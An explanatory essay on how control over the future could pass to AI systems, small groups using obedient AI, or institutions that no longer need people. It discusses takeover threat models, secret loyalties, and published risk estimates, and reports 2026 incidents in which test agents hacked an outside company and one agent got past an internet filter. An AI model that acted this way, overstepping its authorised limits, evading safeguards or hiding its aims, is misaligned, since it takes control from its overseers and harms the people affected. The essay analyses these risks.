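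A person who has the final say is not necessarily the one steering. Suppose 100 policies are possible and an AI adviser shows her only the three it ranks highest. If its ranking is unrelated to hers, her favourite of the three will on average be about 25th on her own list, while the adviser always gets one of its top three. If she insisted on seeing ten options, she would get about her ninth choice on average, but she would have to understand ten policies. If the adviser's ranking were the exact reverse of hers, she could choose freely, but only among the three policies she liked least.

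A ruler also needs to know whether her goals are being met. The chief executive in Barak and Edelman's thought experiment could check advice against market share, but this works only if the figures come from a source other than the adviser. If the adviser writes both the plans and the reports on their results, the ruler could keep believing her goals were being met for years after that had stopped being true.

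Refusing has to be a real option too. If her ministries can no longer work without the adviser, or her staff have lost the skills to prepare an alternative, she can reject a recommendation but has nothing to replace it with. Chin and colleagues list such de-skilling among the ways AI can weaken human control. They also describe AI itself resetting strategic goals, for example when leaders rely on its recommendations about whether to use military force.

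The hardest case is a ruler whose wishes come from the adviser. Other people influence what everyone wants, and good advice sometimes should change it. But an adviser as persuasive as the systems Hackenburg and colleagues tested could persuade her to want whatever it was going to do anyway. She no longer sets the goals if wanting something different wouldn't change what happens, or if her wishes change only when the adviser changes them. This could happen so gradually that nobody, including the ruler, could tell when she stopped setting them.

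Even if she passes all these tests, her subjects may have no say at all, and the four positions below differ on that too.

### An AI system with its own aims

Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Both a democratic world government and a machine that nobody could challenge would qualify. In *Superintelligence*, he argues that the first superintelligent system might improve so quickly that, before any rival caught up, it gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. If its goals conflicted with ours, it could then become the singleton.

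Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), sets out the case in four premises:

1. It is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100.
2. If it is possible, competition and poor coordination mean that somebody will do it.
3. Aligning AI with its designers' goals is hard and many groups may build powerful systems, so somebody will build a misaligned one.
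4. Disempowering humanity is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, so such a system will try.

Dung argues that if a system can disempower humanity and tries to, it will succeed, and concludes that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100. The argument's fourth premise depends on instrumental convergence, which gives a system with long-term goals some reason to want power but doesn't establish how strong that reason is.

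The premises are also hard to combine because they could be true of different systems. The most powerful AI of 2090 might be one that its developers successfully aligned, while the misaligned one belongs to a careless company with a tenth of the computers. The conclusion follows only if the misaligned system can beat the defences that exist when it acts, including other AI. Bostrom's answer is that if the leading system improves fast enough to get far ahead, the others can't contain it, and only its alignment matters. The argument therefore depends heavily on how large a lead the first such system gets. Chess provides no estimate of that lead, and Stockfish's rivals have stayed close behind it for years.

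It is also unclear what people would lose. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) asks what must be true for the empowerment of AI to disempower humans. Chin and colleagues summarise the paper as describing three ways this could happen: AI systems could actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). The ruler who picks from her adviser's shortlist is disenfranchised but not dominated, and she could still live very comfortably.

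### A small group with obedient AI

People who seize power have always needed the help of many others. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take over from Mikhail Gorbachev, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even an established dictator needs soldiers and civil servants to keep doing their jobs.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this need. It identifies three dangers from systems that surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. Leaders could replace people who might refuse an order with an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could give widely used systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. A few people could also have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.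 According to the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and established democracies are vulnerable too.

The argument that a small group could use AI to seize power assumes that developers can train AI systems to obey, unlike the argument that AI itself could take over. One objection is that a developer who can make a system obey can also make it refuse to help with a coup, as Anthropic's constitution already tells Claude to do, and that other companies and governments would probably have comparable systems to defend themselves with. This objection is fairly strong if the person attempting the coup is an outsider who rents a commercial model. It is weaker if they are one of the company's own leaders, who can retrain the model or keep a better version to themselves, or a head of state, who can legally order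 the army to adopt it.

The plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to give AI systems the means to seize a country while removing the people who could otherwise have stopped those systems. If the systems turned out to have aims of their own, they would already have most of what they needed to take control themselves.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could lose control without a plot or a machine rebellion. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas could spread only through people. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to give people what they want, though each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

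Suppose a government gets 90 units of revenue from people's work and 10 from AI companies. If the revenue from people's work stays the same and the revenue from AI companies doubles every two years, the companies will be paying 320 units after ten years, and people's share will have fallen from 90% to 22%. Nobody has become poorer, but when voters and AI companies want different things, the government now has more financial reason to side with the companies. Some oil-rich states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much, have been slow to give those citizens a vote.

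*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they emerged. Because the change is gradual, voters could tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for humans while they still had the power, with capable AI to advise them. Kulveit and his co-authors instead expect institutions to reinforce one another, so that money from AI influences politics, which then protects that money. Each view could be right about different countries. Democracies have often corrected slow problems once voters noticed them, but a population that already has little influence would have fewer ways to respond.

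The same response objects to treating every handover of decisions to AI as a loss. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned system might make it easier for them to get what they want. If the public hands over the means but can still change the ends or take the means back, it could well end up with more control than it has now. Kulveit and his co-authors worry about the point at which the public can no longer take the means back.

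### Institutions that keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that power is the ability to change one's environment, and that people owe most of theirs to technology rather than to the brains they were born with. AI will add to that power. They expect organisations to adopt it over decades, because workplaces, laws and habits change slowly, and much human work to become the supervision of AI. People can supervise AI without approving every action, as engineers already control complicated systems through audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and limits on what each part may access. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep control, since customers dislike unreliable products. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Waymo, which has done better than less careful self-driving car companies.

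Centaur chess, in which a human and an engine play as a team, suggests that people could lose their supervisory role even if AI systems behave as intended. The human supervisor disappeared because she no longer improved the results and slowed the team down in fast games. A company that waits for human approval might similarly lose business to one that doesn't. Regulators could require both to wait, much as tournament organisers ban engines, but only if they have jurisdiction over both companies and can enforce the rule. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an organisation may keep a human in charge so that somebody can change the goal, which a chess team never needed.

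In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which is an AI takeover. They agreed that if strong general AI were developed and deployed in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. This narrows the disagreement considerably. Much of the case for institutions staying in control is a forecast that such systems won't arrive soon, so it offers less reassurance to anyone who thinks they will.

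Even if the forecast is right, "institutions" could mean a parliament or the board of an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about engineering and commercial incentives apply to both.

### How people have put numbers on these outcomes

Most published probabilities concern an AI takeover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in a 2021 report that power-seeking AI had about a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave his own probability for each of six steps, assuming the ones before it, and multiplied them:

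0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

The third factor is Carlsmith's probability that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his overall estimate. He later put that estimate above 10%.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Among those asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. Another group was asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10%. The second scenario is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. The difference suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording, although the samples weren't identical.

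In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants debated one another for months before giving final estimates. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. These estimates exclude futures in which everyone survives but a machine or a dictator makes all the important decisions, so we can infer little from them about who would steer.

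There is less information about the other outcomes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that some of the dangers it discusses are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment, but calls this only a guess. All of these numbers are judgements, because there are no past superintelligences from which to count how often each outcome occurred.

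### Who decided in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

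On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a Press Trust of India report, says the company stopped the agent's training run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

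The developers could still stop their systems, but they were slower to notice the need. In July, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew whose agents had done it. None of this is good evidence about a superintelligence. These systems broke rules in ways that people eventually detected, and we have no reason to think they were seriously trying to prevent a pause. A system that hid its aims well would have given its developers no reason to pause.

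The companies also decided when to go ahead with development and release. On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules, and two days later it began releasing the model. It limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, which is a sensible precaution against criminals but also creates the kind of exclusive access that Forethought warns about. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

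The US government has mostly asked for voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a non-binding accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The next day, New York City's council heard testimony on AI risk from the companies and from people who had recently left them. The hearing let some elected representatives ask questions but gave them no power over the models.

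Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an amending law that took effect a week earlier postpones the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's rules on models apply mainly to models placed on the EU market, so a developer that keeps its best system for its own use may avoid most of those rules.
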